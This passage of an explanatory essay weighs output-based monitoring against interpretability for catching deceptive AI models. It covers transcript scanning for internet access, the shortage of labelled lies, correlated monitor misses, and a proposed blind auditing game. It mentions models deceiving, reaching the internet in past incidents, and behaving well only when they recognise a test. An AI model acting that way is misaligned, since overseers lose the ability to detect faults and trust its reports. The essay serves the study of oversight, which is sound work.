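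A model's stated reasons are less likely to mislead a monitor that looks for facts. To find past incidents, Anthropic scanned its records for signs of internet access, such as public addresses, and then had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts that the scan picked out. The search found the four incidents already known and no others of similar severity. The scan ignored the model's reasons, so they could not stop it from flagging a transcript, but this method works only for dangers that leave such signs.

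A more basic objection, which Lewis Smith, Bilal Chughtai and Neel Nanda set out in late 2025, is that nobody has enough labelled examples to test a detector of deception. A false statement may be a lie, a mistake, part of a role the user requested, or a phrase that training has made automatic. To label it as a lie, someone needs to know what the model was trying to do, which is what the detector is supposed to reveal. In the case of Mythos 5, for example, AISI had the full transcripts and months to study them, but it still calls motivated reasoning a likely but not established explanation.

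That May, Nanda had argued in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* that internal methods make too many errors, and leave too much of a network unexplained, to rule out deception. He did not think outputs could rule it out either, since a capable model might behave well whenever it was being watched. He advised treating interpretability as one of several layers of defence, useful because it may fail in different ways from other methods.

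How useful depends on the overlap between those failures:

P(both miss) = P(text monitor misses) × P(probe misses, given that the text monitor missed)

Suppose a text monitor misses 30% of dangerous runs and a probe misses 20%. Together they miss only 6% if their failures are independent, but 20% if the probe fails only on runs that the text monitor also misses. Developers usually report how a probe performs over all cases, but as an extra layer it helps only when the text looks innocent, and those cases have the fewest labels.

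Nanda and Amodei could both be right. Nanda's position is hard to dispute as a description of present methods. Amodei would answer that methods improve, and that they become more necessary as models get better at recognising tests and do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

### A comparison that would decide it

The auditing games come close to the right experiment. A better version would use many models, some with a serious fault and some without, and auditors who did not know which were which. Every team would get the same time, computing power and access to training data. One group of teams would see only outputs, another would also see written reasoning, and a third would also have the weights and activations. The organisers would fix the share of models without a serious fault that a team may flag, so that no group could win by flagging more models.

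Testing whether internal access helps auditors find faults takes many faulty models. If auditors with text find 60% of the faults and auditors with internal access find 80%, each group would need about 80 faulty models to have an 80% chance of showing a statistically significant difference. The game that Marks and colleagues ran used one faulty model. Groups could use fewer than 80 if they examined the same models and did not share results.

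Some of the faults that auditors are asked to find should be ones that arose by accident. Google's misdirected penalty is a good example, because the company had a comparison run without the penalty and knew afterwards what had gone wrong. Developers could save such models and give them to auditors who don't know about the fault. Other faults should include a tendency to behave well only when the model recognises a test. The organisers should check the model's true behaviour in settings that the auditors never see.

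If the group with internal access found faults that the others missed, both accidental and planted, at the same rate of false accusations, it would be hard to argue that outputs and written reasoning are enough. If it did no better over several rounds, including on models whose written reasoning reveals little, developers would have good reason to focus on better tests and on keeping the chain of thought readable.
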